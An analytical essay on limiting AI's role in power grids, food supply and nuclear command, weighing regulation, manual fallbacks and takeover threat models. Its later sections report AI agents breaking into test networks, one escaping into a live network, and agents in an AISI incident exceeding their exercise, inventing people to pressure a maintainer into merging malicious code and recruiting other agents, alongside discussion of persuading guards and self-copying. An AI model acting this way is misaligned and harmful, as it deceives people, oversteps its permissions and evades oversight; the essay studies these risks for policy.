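The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that nuclear and AI threats may become "interlaced". Some invented numbers show how that would affect a comparison of the two risks. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe over some period, including a 2% chance of one that AI helps cause. Suppose also that there is a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe that doesn't involve nuclear weapons, and ignore the small chance that both happen.

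| Where the wars that AI helps cause are counted | Nuclear risk | AI risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under nuclear risk | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Under AI risk | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Under both | 5% | 6% | 11% |

The ranking reverses between the first two rows, although nothing about the world has changed. The last row overstates the total because it counts the same wars twice, a mistake forecasters could easily make when answering separate questions about nuclear and AI catastrophe.

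The table also leaves out any wars that AI prevents. If better AI-enabled warning and communication removed one percentage point of nuclear risk, a world without AI would have a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe. AI would then contribute to two of the five percentage points of risk but raise the total by only one. Funders would learn more by asking what a particular measure would prevent. For instance, a submarine that AI can't find reduces a danger that belongs to both categories.

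## Can AI be kept out of power grids and food supply?

Governments can no longer keep AI entirely out of power grids and food supply. Utilities, farms and supermarkets already use it for forecasting and planning, and some use it to run equipment. Governments could still keep AI from directly controlling the most important parts of the grid, and they could require owners to prove they can operate without it. So far, the main laws and official guidance do little of either.

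### Where AI already works in electricity

Grids can store only a little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as customers are using at any moment. Utilities therefore depend on predictions, and *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) lists forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first among their main uses of AI. A utility may also use AI without choosing to, because the wind and sunshine forecasts it buys may come from an AI model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its physics-based model since February 2025.

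In control rooms, AI is mostly used to advise the people who give the instructions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes software that gives staff recommendations in real time so they can decide faster when something goes wrong. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Energy Department is paying for similar tools. ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026).

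Automatic control by AI is more common at the edges of the grid. Tesla and other companies sell software that predicts electricity prices, bids in the market, and charges or discharges a large battery without anyone approving each trade. In 2018 Google let an AI system directly adjust the cooling in some of its data centres, after two years of using it only to make suggestions to staff. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) reports that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. "Operational technology" means computers that control physical equipment. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, wrote the guidance with other American agencies and six allied governments.

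AI that detects faults on a power grid can either advise operators or control the grid itself. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, by a committee of electrical engineers, lists neural networks that detect high-impedance faults as an emerging application. A typical high-impedance fault is a live wire lying on dry ground, which can start a fire or kill someone but may draw too little current to trigger ordinary protection. A program that detects the wire could alert the control room or cut the power itself.

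Utilities have reasons to move slowly. One expert told Wilden that most of them "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". PJM, the largest American grid operator, concluded from its own trials that AI has enormous potential but will take time to deliver it (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for grid operators from Idaho National Laboratory, cites data showing that 95% of organisations get little or no measurable return from AI. That figure covers many industries, so it may not describe utilities well. If it does, a utility would lose less by giving up AI today than by giving it up after ten years of building its operations around it.

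### Automation that is faster than any operator

Power grids used automatic controls long before machine learning. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when they cross limits set by an engineer. It has to act in a fraction of a second, because a short circuit can destroy equipment and disrupt neighbouring lines. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, the final collapse took less than a minute, leaving operators almost no time to work out what was happening.

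| Task | Time available | What does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short-circuited line | About a tenth of a second | Relays with fixed settings |
| Correct small imbalances | Every four seconds in Texas | Signals calculated from a formula |
| Set the output of each power station | Every five minutes in Texas | An optimisation program, with operators watching |
| Plan the next day's production | Hours | An optimisation program that uses forecasts, some of them from AI |
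| Decide what to repair first | Days or weeks | Staff, sometimes with advice from AI |

A person who had to approve a grid correction every four seconds would face 21,600 of them a day, so human-in-the-loop control of the whole grid is impossible, with or without AI. A government can only choose which kind of automation to allow. There is a good argument for using the older kind in the fastest jobs, because an engineer can read a relay's settings and test it just above and just below the limit. A learned model may work well for years and then behave unexpectedly in conditions missing from its training data. CISA warns that such models can also become less accurate as equipment and operations change.

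This makes the legal definition of AI unusually important. CISA uses a definition from American law that covers any system making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Its guidance also classifies some fixed-rule control routines and safety systems as AI, even though they don't use machine learning. A ban written with that definition could outlaw the automation that prevents blackouts. Montana's act, described below, limits its definition to systems based on machine learning, and a rule keeping AI out of grids would need a similar limit.

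### Food has no control room

Nobody runs the food supply as a whole, so AI enters it one machine or one company at a time. Many tractors steer themselves by satellite along a planned line, which does not require machine learning. John Deere also sells a sprayer that uses cameras to distinguish weeds from crops and opens individual nozzles while driving at up to 15 miles an hour. Having the farmer approve each spray would make the machine too slow to be useful, and a mistake usually wastes some herbicide or damages part of a crop. A driverless tractor can do more harm because it could hit someone. The farmer is typically a human on the loop, supervising the tractor through a phone or tablet.

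In cold chains, the refrigerated warehouses and lorries that keep food from spoiling, ordinary thermostats control the temperature, so the freezers would stay cold if AI stopped working. AI is mostly an addition that predicts when a compressor will fail or plans a delivery route.

Ordering would be harder to take back from software. A supermarket chain with 500 shops that each sell 20,000 products would have to make 10 million decisions a day about how much of each product to send to each shop. Software forecasts sales and places many of these orders automatically, and staff may look only at the unusual ones. The chain no longer employs enough people to go back to making every decision by hand. It could go back to simpler formulas based on last week's sales, but it would probably have more waste and more empty shelves.

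Noah Smith fears a future in which AI writes all farm software and too few people can repair it. A rule against AI controlling farm machinery would still permit a tractor to run a program that an AI system wrote but that contains no AI. A ban on AI-written code would be much harder to enforce, because an inspector generally cannot tell from a finished program whether AI wrote it.

### What the rules require of operators

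The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its best-known recent action on AI concerns the electricity AI uses. In a draft alert, NERC (2026) told grid companies to change how they model, monitor and protect against very large computing loads, such as data centres. The final version in May listed seven essential actions and gave companies until 3 August to respond. NERC acted because these loads had cut their consumption within seconds, too fast for operators to react, a problem that keeping AI out of grid control rooms would not solve.

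NERC's security standards do not mention AI, but utilities still cannot use it wherever they want, according to a commentator on Energy Central. The standards restrict who and what can connect to important control systems. But most of the grid's computer systems are classed as low-impact and have fewer security requirements, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), FERC approved a tougher standard for these systems because a coordinated attack on many small facilities could do far more damage than an attack on one. In a January 2026 roadmap quoted by the American Public Power Association, NERC warns that a growing share of the equipment that runs the grid is outside the stricter standards.

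CISA's voluntary guidance comes closest to an exclusion rule. The agency advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for physical equipment. It recommends that owners limit active AI control without a human in the loop and remain able to fall back to older automation or manual operation. It also advises them to set performance thresholds below which they switch the AI off, and to send data out of the control network instead of giving the AI a permanent connection into it. Staff should practise checking the AI against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses.

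The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Food supply is not on that list, and a program that only forecasts demand or trades electricity would probably not count as a safety component. The rules for high-risk systems do not forbid automatic control, but makers must design the systems so that people can override or stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them, monitor how they perform, keep their logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

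These duties have not started. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Older systems also get a grace period. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the amendment clarifies its scope. Under the original act, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Control equipment often lasts for decades, so some of it could remain exempt for a long time.

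### How two American states retreated

As introduced, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required yearly tests of a plan for running the facility without AI. Legislators removed both requirements. Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the version that became law, requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator may write after the AI is in use. A plan written to meet federal requirements is enough.

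The act exempts AI that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a decision. It also exempts software that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, as long as a usage policy bans unlawful content. A chatbot that advised a control room to disconnect half a city could therefore be exempt. The act's main purpose is to protect private computing from government, and any state restriction on private computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored". A Montana agency that wanted to exclude AI from power stations would have to meet that test, although a later legislature could change the test. In Ohio, a House committee has approved a similar bill, but the full House had not passed it by August 2026.

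California started from the opposite position. The first version of its bill SB 833 declared an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing any plan on critical infrastructure, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), a legislative tracking page with the bill's text and history. Amendments changed this to a requirement that a person monitor the AI in real time and approve each plan or action. They then allowed the agency to review the AI's actions periodically instead if oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). The bill covered energy as well as food and agriculture, but only where state agencies were in charge, which would have left out most farms and utilities. The Senate passed it 37–0, but an Assembly committee shelved it in August 2026.

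Legislators may have weakened these bills because of lobbying, cost or honest doubts about whether they would work. California's exception addressed a real problem, since a person cannot approve actions that have to happen every few seconds. That problem does not explain why Montana dropped its annual test, because nobody has to approve actions quickly to practise running a power station without AI.

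### What a failure costs

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The hackers also corrupted the devices that let the control rooms operate breakers remotely, so technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Two months later, the companies' control systems were still not fully working, but customers had electricity because staff ran the substations manually.

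The attack did not involve AI, but it is good evidence about what happens when a utility loses its control software. The outage was short because the equipment still had hand-operated switches and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. A more automated utility, with fewer technicians and substations farther apart, might have taken days to restore power. The attack was also small enough that crews could visit all thirty substations in an evening, which they could not do if a failure hit every substation in a country at once.

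The best recent example from the food supply is an attack on United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler that delivers to more than 30,000 locations and is the main distributor for Whole Foods. The company detected intruders on 5 June 2025 and shut down its network, including its ordering systems. Shops ran short of some products. Staff kept part of the business going with manual workarounds, and restoring electronic ordering and invoicing took about three weeks. UNFI told investors it had lost between $350 million and $400 million in sales, roughly a fifth of what it normally sells in three weeks. No good count exists of how many shoppers were affected.

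The company still had food in the warehouses, lorries and drivers, but it had lost an efficient way of knowing what to send where. Shoppers could buy other brands or go to other shops, so the attack came nowhere near causing the hunger that Smith worries about. They would have had fewer alternatives if every big wholesaler had used the same ordering software and it had failed everywhere on the same day. A food regulator should therefore probably worry less about how much AI any one company uses than about how many companies depend on the same system.

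### Which exclusion rules could work

AI is much easier to exclude from nuclear launch decisions than from power grids or the food supply. In the United States, one government owns all the nuclear weapons, only the president can order their use, and no president has done so since 1945. Refusing to automate that decision does no harm in peacetime, because the decision can wait. By contrast, the country's roughly 3,000 electric utilities and 1.9 million farms make decisions constantly. A delay of minutes can cause a blackout, and a delay of days can leave food to rot.

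A full ban is impractical because it would have to cover weather forecasts, maintenance schedules and supermarket orders, where AI does little direct harm and often saves money. Worse forecasts can also make a grid less safe. Suppose demand is 60,000 megawatts and AI cuts the typical forecasting error from 3% to 2%. Without AI, the operator would have to allow for an error of 1,800 megawatts instead of 1,200, which means keeping another 600 megawatts on standby, about the output of a large power station. A country could pay for that, but the ban would add very little protection, because operators can check forecasts against actual demand as the day goes on.

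**A ban on automatic control by machine learning** looks practical for the high-voltage grid's control rooms, protective relays and largest power stations. These are relatively few, regulators already inspect many of them, and they already run on fixed-rule automation. The ban would let AI advise operators but not send commands to equipment. It would be a poor fit for weed sprayers, building thermostats and home batteries, which are too numerous to inspect and mostly harmless individually.

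Small devices can cause harm when one program controls many of them. If one company's software controlled a million home batteries of 5 kilowatts each, it could switch 5,000 megawatts at once, as much as several large power stations produce. A ban based on the size of each device would not cover that software, so the threshold should depend on how much power a single program can switch. FERC's reasoning about coordinated attacks on small facilities supports this approach.

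Owners would also have to know where their AI is. CISA reports that some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and advises owners to make suppliers disclose it and let owners turn it off. A ban would be hard to obey unless the law required suppliers to do both. Automation bias could also undermine the rule if tired operators accepted every action the software recommended.

**A mandatory manual fallback** is the most practicable of the three because it works for both utilities and food companies and doesn't depend on a perfect definition of AI. Owners could use any software they liked, provided they could keep essential services running without it. The fallback need not be fully manual. Nobody can balance a grid by hand every four seconds, so a utility would fall back on fixed-rule automation supervised by people. A wholesaler could fall back on standing orders, with each shop automatically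 getting what it received the week before.

A regulator can check whether owners can run their systems without AI by making them do it. For example, it could order a utility to turn off its AI for a few days in mild weather and see whether the power stays on. The test should last longer than one shift, since UNFI needed workarounds for weeks, and it should assume that the normal communication links are down, as they were in Ukraine. Small farms and shops could be exempt, because their failure would affect few people.

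The main obstacle is cost. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it, so owners have to pay for training and spare staff that they may not need for years. A company that skips this spending saves money, but its customers bear most of the harm from a blackout or food shortage. Voluntary guidance is therefore unlikely to be enough, and lawmakers could reasonably start with an annual test like the one Montana removed from its bill.

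## Would keeping AI out of these systems be enough?

Barring AI from nuclear launch, food supply and power grids would make some disasters less likely, but it probably wouldn't be enough to make AI safe. An engineered disease could kill billions without involving any of these systems. AI models have also broken into well-defended test networks, and an AI system might trick or pay people to do what it can't do itself. The rules are easier to defend on the more modest grounds that they would slow down an AI that had gone wrong and limit what it could destroy.

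### The case for locking down the physical world

Lee argues in Understanding AI that people came to dominate nature through large societies in which specialists make tools for other specialists. He imagines sending a modern weapons expert back 100,000 years. She would know far more than the local Neanderthals, but she would starve, or they would kill her, long before she could make a gun. A superintelligent AI would start out in much the same position, with plenty of ideas but without the tools to carry them out.

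Lee then considers two takeover plans from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about AI dominance. One uses microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. A 2006 scientific review was inconclusive about whether such machines were feasible, and even today's chip factories cost billions of dollars. The other plan uses a lethal virus, which might be easier to make but would kill the people who keep the AI running. Lee writes that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop, and so would the AI. Few robots in 2023 could repair a power line or replace a failed server, and he expected it to take decades for robots to do a large share of physical work, which would give people that long to change course.

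He also doubts that an AI could recruit accomplices. They would have to keep the plot secret from their friends and families for months or years. Old friends and face-to-face conversations persuade people most easily, but an AI has no friends and cannot meet anyone in person.

Lee also found the history of hacking reassuring. An expert told him the three most important attacks on physical facilities in the previous 15 years were a computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, and a 2021 ransomware attack that closed an American fuel pipeline for a few days. Even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, Lee would consider them a nuisance, not a threat to human existence. He expects billions of AI systems with different goals, many of them helping defenders, so he thinks the first superintelligence would not automatically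 win. He recommends running safety-critical computers on separate networks with staff on site, and keeping military drones under human control.

Jennifer Sensiba proposes similar limits in CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety*. She borrows the idea from emergency management that a disaster happens only when a hazard reaches something vulnerable. A landslide in an empty valley, for example, harms nobody. She expects computers to shrink until someone can build a dangerous AI at home, where no regulator would notice, so she wants to protect what it could reach. She would ban AI from controlling power generation, gas lines and water treatment, limit how many other resources one program may control, and deny AI access to weapons and dangerous chemicals.

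*If you are worried about dangerous AI* proposes a treaty against remotely controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones. An AI skilled at hacking could take over either kind, but a pilot in a cockpit would hopefully refuse to bomb their own parliament. If a treaty proved impossible, militaries could at least keep few such weapons and require people to arm them by hand.

A superintelligence would also have to obey physics, information theory and the limits of computation, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. The printed tables of random codes that James Fearon recommends for nuclear messages illustrate one such limit. If each code is truly random and the sender uses it only once, the scrambled text could equally well stand for any message of the same length, so even a superintelligence could not recover the original from it. An attacker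 could still steal the table, however.

Put together, the argument that exclusion is enough has four premises:

1. People can list all the systems through which AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. An AI that nobody has given access to those systems cannot get it.
3. People who do have access will not use it on the AI's behalf.
4. Governments and companies will keep to the rule as AI becomes more useful.

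The argument holds only if all four premises are true. In that case, an AI's goals would hardly matter. Nobody would have to solve alignment first, and the rule would also protect against AI built by criminals or hostile governments.

### What the list leaves out

A RAND study published in May 2025 helps test whether launch, food and power are the right list. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three tried to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count disasters that left enough survivors to revive the species.

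The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. The team considered three routes, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025): a government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or falsified data, or it might take control of weapons without permission. But Vermeer writes that even an AI that controlled all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads could not target everybody, irradiate all the farmland, or produce as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

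The RAND team could not say whether pathogens were a likely route to extinction, but did not rule them out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. The 2022 forecasting tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require a disease to kill more than 99.9999% of people. The team thought a combination of pathogens might come close. But isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them after the people who maintained its power supply had died.

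Deliberate overheating of the planet was the most serious challenge to the hypothesis. Vermeer's team thought people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could leave nowhere habitable. The study called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted in The Sociable, though RAND found it unclear how AI would help. Anyone attempting it would also have to hide a huge industrial programme from scientists who measure the atmosphere.

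Excluding AI from nuclear launch, food and power systems would do little about pathogens or industrial gases, because those dangers depend on laboratories and chemical plants. Lawmakers could add laboratories and chemical plants to the list, and Sensiba's ban on access to dangerous chemicals is a start. But an exclusion rule limits only what an AI controls. A chatbot could still help a terrorist plan a biological attack, because the terrorist would provide the laboratory and do the physical work. Preventing that would depend on other measures, such as models that refuse to help and suppliers that check their customers.

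A disease also wouldn't have to nearly wipe out humanity to refute the exclusion claim. One that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, even with more than 7 billion people left alive. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on heat-trapping chemicals, all of which would help no matter who or what started the disaster.

RAND's study does give the exclusion claim some support. The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

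- the goal of doing so
- control of the key physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without them.

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. A rule that reliably denied AI the key physical systems would therefore be enough to prevent extinction, even if it did nothing about the AI's goals. But the rule would have to cover the right systems and keep out an AI that was trying to get in.

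Critics of the study replied that killing everyone is the wrong test, because conquerors rarely need to do it. In May 1940 German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of roughly 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained similar power over humanity could take its time over whatever it did next. On this view, the relevant threshold is loss of control, which is much easier to reach than immediate extinction. The critics also doubt that researchers can predict what methods a far more intelligent AI would use.

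The Dutch example is weaker than it looks because a German army was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI without soldiers or robots would need people to enforce its orders. The objection about unknown methods is stronger, and it applies to every exclusion list. Three researchers' failure to think of another way for an AI to cause extinction is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Vermeer himself thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

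### Breaking in

A rule against using AI in a power station binds the station's owner, but it doesn't stop an AI from breaking in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gives results from the hardest hacking test so far by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

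AISI had spent five months building the network, followed many recommended security practices, and did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The same day, Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress changes the risks for all organisations.

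The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A real company might have noticed an intruder within those 15 hours.

AI models are also getting better at attacking industrial equipment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The consultancy Booz Allen later tested models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios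 and got from a breach at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cyber security services, so it benefits from alarming results, but AISI's findings support the same conclusion.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Doubling every 4.7 months means a nearly sixfold increase in a year, compared with almost threefold at the slower rate.

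Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes finding software flaws from exploiting them. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both. The distinction matters to defenders because owners who fix known flaws quickly have some protection against a model that is good only at exploiting them, while a utility that keeps its control equipment for decades has less.

Running critical computers on separate networks, as Lee advises, would still make attacks much harder, but not impossible. The worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, the first attack on Lee's list, is widely believed to have reached computers with no internet connection because somebody carried it in. Nuclear command systems are harder targets than anything in these tests, partly because people have to check the order and turn the keys. The results are therefore much better evidence about power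 stations than about missiles.

They also undermine Lee's calculation about future attacks. Three serious attacks in 15 years, multiplied by 100, is 20 a year. The world could probably cope with that many if they were spread out, but 20 in one afternoon could be far worse, because Ukraine's remedy of sending technicians to each substation would not work everywhere at once. An attacker that can run another copy of itself for a few hundred dollars has little reason to spread its attacks out.

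### Getting people to help

In July 2026, AISI accidentally discovered that some AI agents had gone beyond a hacking exercise and acted against real people and organisations. It had given several models internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the person who had to approve the change. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

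Lee could cite the refusal as evidence for his view, since the agent had no friends to call on and failed to win a stranger's trust. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Human vigilance stopped the agents, and there was no technical barrier behind it. AISI adds that it cannot yet tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

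The incident also challenges Lee's assumption that an AI's accomplices would have to be human. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Unlike human accomplices, AI agents don't have families who might notice that something is wrong.

Human helpers need not be loyal either, or even know what they are helping with. Lee uses the atomic bomb to show how many people a new weapon requires, but most of the tens of thousands who worked on it did not know what they were building. Their employer paid them and told them not to ask questions. An AI with money and a convincing company could hire people the same way, although it would lack the government authority that kept the bomb project secret.

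*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an If Anyone Builds It piece co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that an AI can gain influence without deceiving anyone. Suppose an AI may talk to only one person, Alice, who uses its advice to build new technology. She consulted it because no human could design the technology alone, so she will have to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the physical world through her. An exclusion rule would not apply, because Alice controls the equipment.

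Yudkowsky once played the part of a confined AI in a private chat and persuaded the other player to let him out, winning $20. This shows that a person who has agreed to say no can change their mind, but one game with so little at stake is poor evidence about the people who guard nuclear weapons.

Requiring several people to agree makes persuasion much harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one guard and must persuade three who decide independently. Its chance of success is then 1 in 1,000, but if it can try at 1,000 sites, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This protection therefore works much better for a few missile bases than for thousands of laboratories and utilities, unless guards report failed attempts quickly enough to warn other sites.

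### Pressure to relax the rule

Developers now connect their models to the internet and let them run code, and technology companies offer assistants that can read a customer's email, photos and calendar. Fifteen years ago, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, sceptics said nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. But an AI sealed in concrete would be safe but useless, and a company that restricted its AI too tightly would lose business to one that didn't.

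This is good evidence that a broad rule against giving AI access would erode. It is weaker evidence that a rule covering only nuclear launch would, because no company earns more by letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Power grids and the food supply are more like email, since AI can save money there every day.

Safeguards can erode without anybody breaking a rule. When AISI tested earlier models, it judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. If an institute that exists to study dangerous AI can fall behind, a water company probably can too.

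The proposed ban on remotely controlled weapons shows how hard it is to withdraw weapons already in use. *If you are worried about dangerous AI* called for acting while arsenals were small, but acknowledged that both sides in Ukraine were already using armed drones. Concern about what a future AI might do with such weapons is unlikely to persuade armies that rely on them to give them up.

Robots could weaken Lee's argument in a similar way, because it depends on AI needing people to maintain its power supply and data centres. If robots took over that work, an AI could survive without people, and one of RAND's four requirements would be met without anyone intending it. Lee would want society to consider this before deploying large numbers of robots. In practice, companies would make much of that decision separately, for one warehouse or repair crew at a time.

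### AI that people can stop, and AI that they can't

Some people who worry about extinction dismiss the debate about giving AI access to weapons, because they think that access would not decide whether humanity survives. They argue that if operators eventually stop an AI that is using weapons against their wishes, it was not capable of ending humanity, however much damage it did. If the operators never stop it, it was capable enough to have acquired weapons by itself.

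An AI's ability to resist people could easily depend on what it controls when they notice the problem, but this reasoning treats that ability as fixed. Engineers might be able to stop a program in its first week by cutting the power to one data centre. If the same program controlled armed drones around the building, it might hold the engineers off until it had copied itself elsewhere, and cutting the power would then no longer stop it.

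An AI's ability to copy itself may matter more than its ability to get weapons. In another RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Drastic measures would severely disrupt essential services, and they would not be fully effective because the internet has too many alternative routes. Specialised AI that hunts down other AI remains speculative and might itself get out of control. This suggests that the most important thing to keep out of an AI's control is the computing hardware it could copy itself onto, which limits on AI in launch, food and power systems would not cover.

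The dilemma's defenders reasonably reply that an AI that fired a few nuclear missiles would give every government a reason to shut down data centres. A patient AI might therefore avoid weapons and acquire money and influence instead, and a rule keeping AI out of physical systems would not prevent that.

But the dilemma is only about extinction. If an AI killed 50 million people before engineers shut it down, that would count under the dilemma as a case where access to weapons made no difference. Survivors could at least learn from such a disaster and prevent the next one, but extinction would leave no survivors. A rule that would have saved those 50 million people is worth having.

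### Buying time and limiting damage

Exclusion can give people time to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a rogue AI needs one day to do serious damage if it already controls a dangerous system, and 30 days if it has to break in first. Suppose also that people have the same chance each day of detecting it and shutting it down. With invented detection rates, these are its chances of succeeding:

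| Daily chance that people stop the AI | It already has control (1 day) | It has to break in (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 4% |
| 1% | 99% | 74% |

The rule prevents most of the disasters when people are good at detecting a rogue AI, but when they are bad at it, the AI usually succeeds anyway. The rule is therefore worth much more to an owner who also pays for monitoring. In the July incident, the agents' unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. The agents had set off the alarm by causing unusual network traffic, so a more careful agent might have gone unnoticed for longer.

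Exclusion works best against today's AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems cannot cause loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But Axios reported this in September, and AISI's December results suggest that getting into systems is becoming easier for AI.

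Exclusion can also limit damage when nobody notices a problem in time. Under Sensiba's cap on resources, a program that went wrong could misuse only what it had been allowed to control. If soldiers had to arm each drone by hand, a hacker who took over a thousand drones could not arm them. Neither measure requires anyone to predict the AI's goals. Lee adds that terrorists and foreign governments will probably attack the same systems even if no superintelligence does, so money spent protecting them would not be wasted.

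Excluding AI therefore lowers the risk, but it is necessary only in systems where the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. Nuclear launch is one of these, at least until someone can show that an AI would almost never make a mistake, and nobody knows how to show that. Exclusion is probably not necessary for a supermarket's ordering software, because a company that can fall back on standing orders could survive a failure.

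Keeping AI out of nuclear launch, food and power systems would not be enough on its own to make AI safe, even if the rule were perfectly enforced. A terrorist could still get AI's help with a pathogen, and the indirect routes to nuclear war would remain open. Excluding AI from more systems would help, but the rule would have to cover laboratories, chemical plants, robots and data centres, where much of AI's value lies, and it would still not cover the advice AI gives. Vermeer doubts that AI could easily kill everyone, but still recommends investing in AI safety research as well as protecting against the physical dangers.

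## How could AI's role in nuclear command be limited further, and could the limits be checked?

Governments could limit AI in nuclear command much further than they have, and most of the available limits would make a country safer even if its rivals ignored them. Checking whether a rival keeps to its own limits is far harder, because inspectors can't see what a program has permission to do the way they can count missiles.

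### Limits on design and operation

The limit with the smallest drawbacks would bar machine-learning programs from composing, altering, checking or routing the coded message that carries a president's order. This would prevent a learned program from producing a false order with valid codes, which the crews would have no reason to refuse. Ordinary software can check exactly whether a code matches, so a learned program that was right 99.99% of the time would be worse. The military would give up automatic rerouting around jamming, but AI could still monitor the communication links and show operators which ones are failing.

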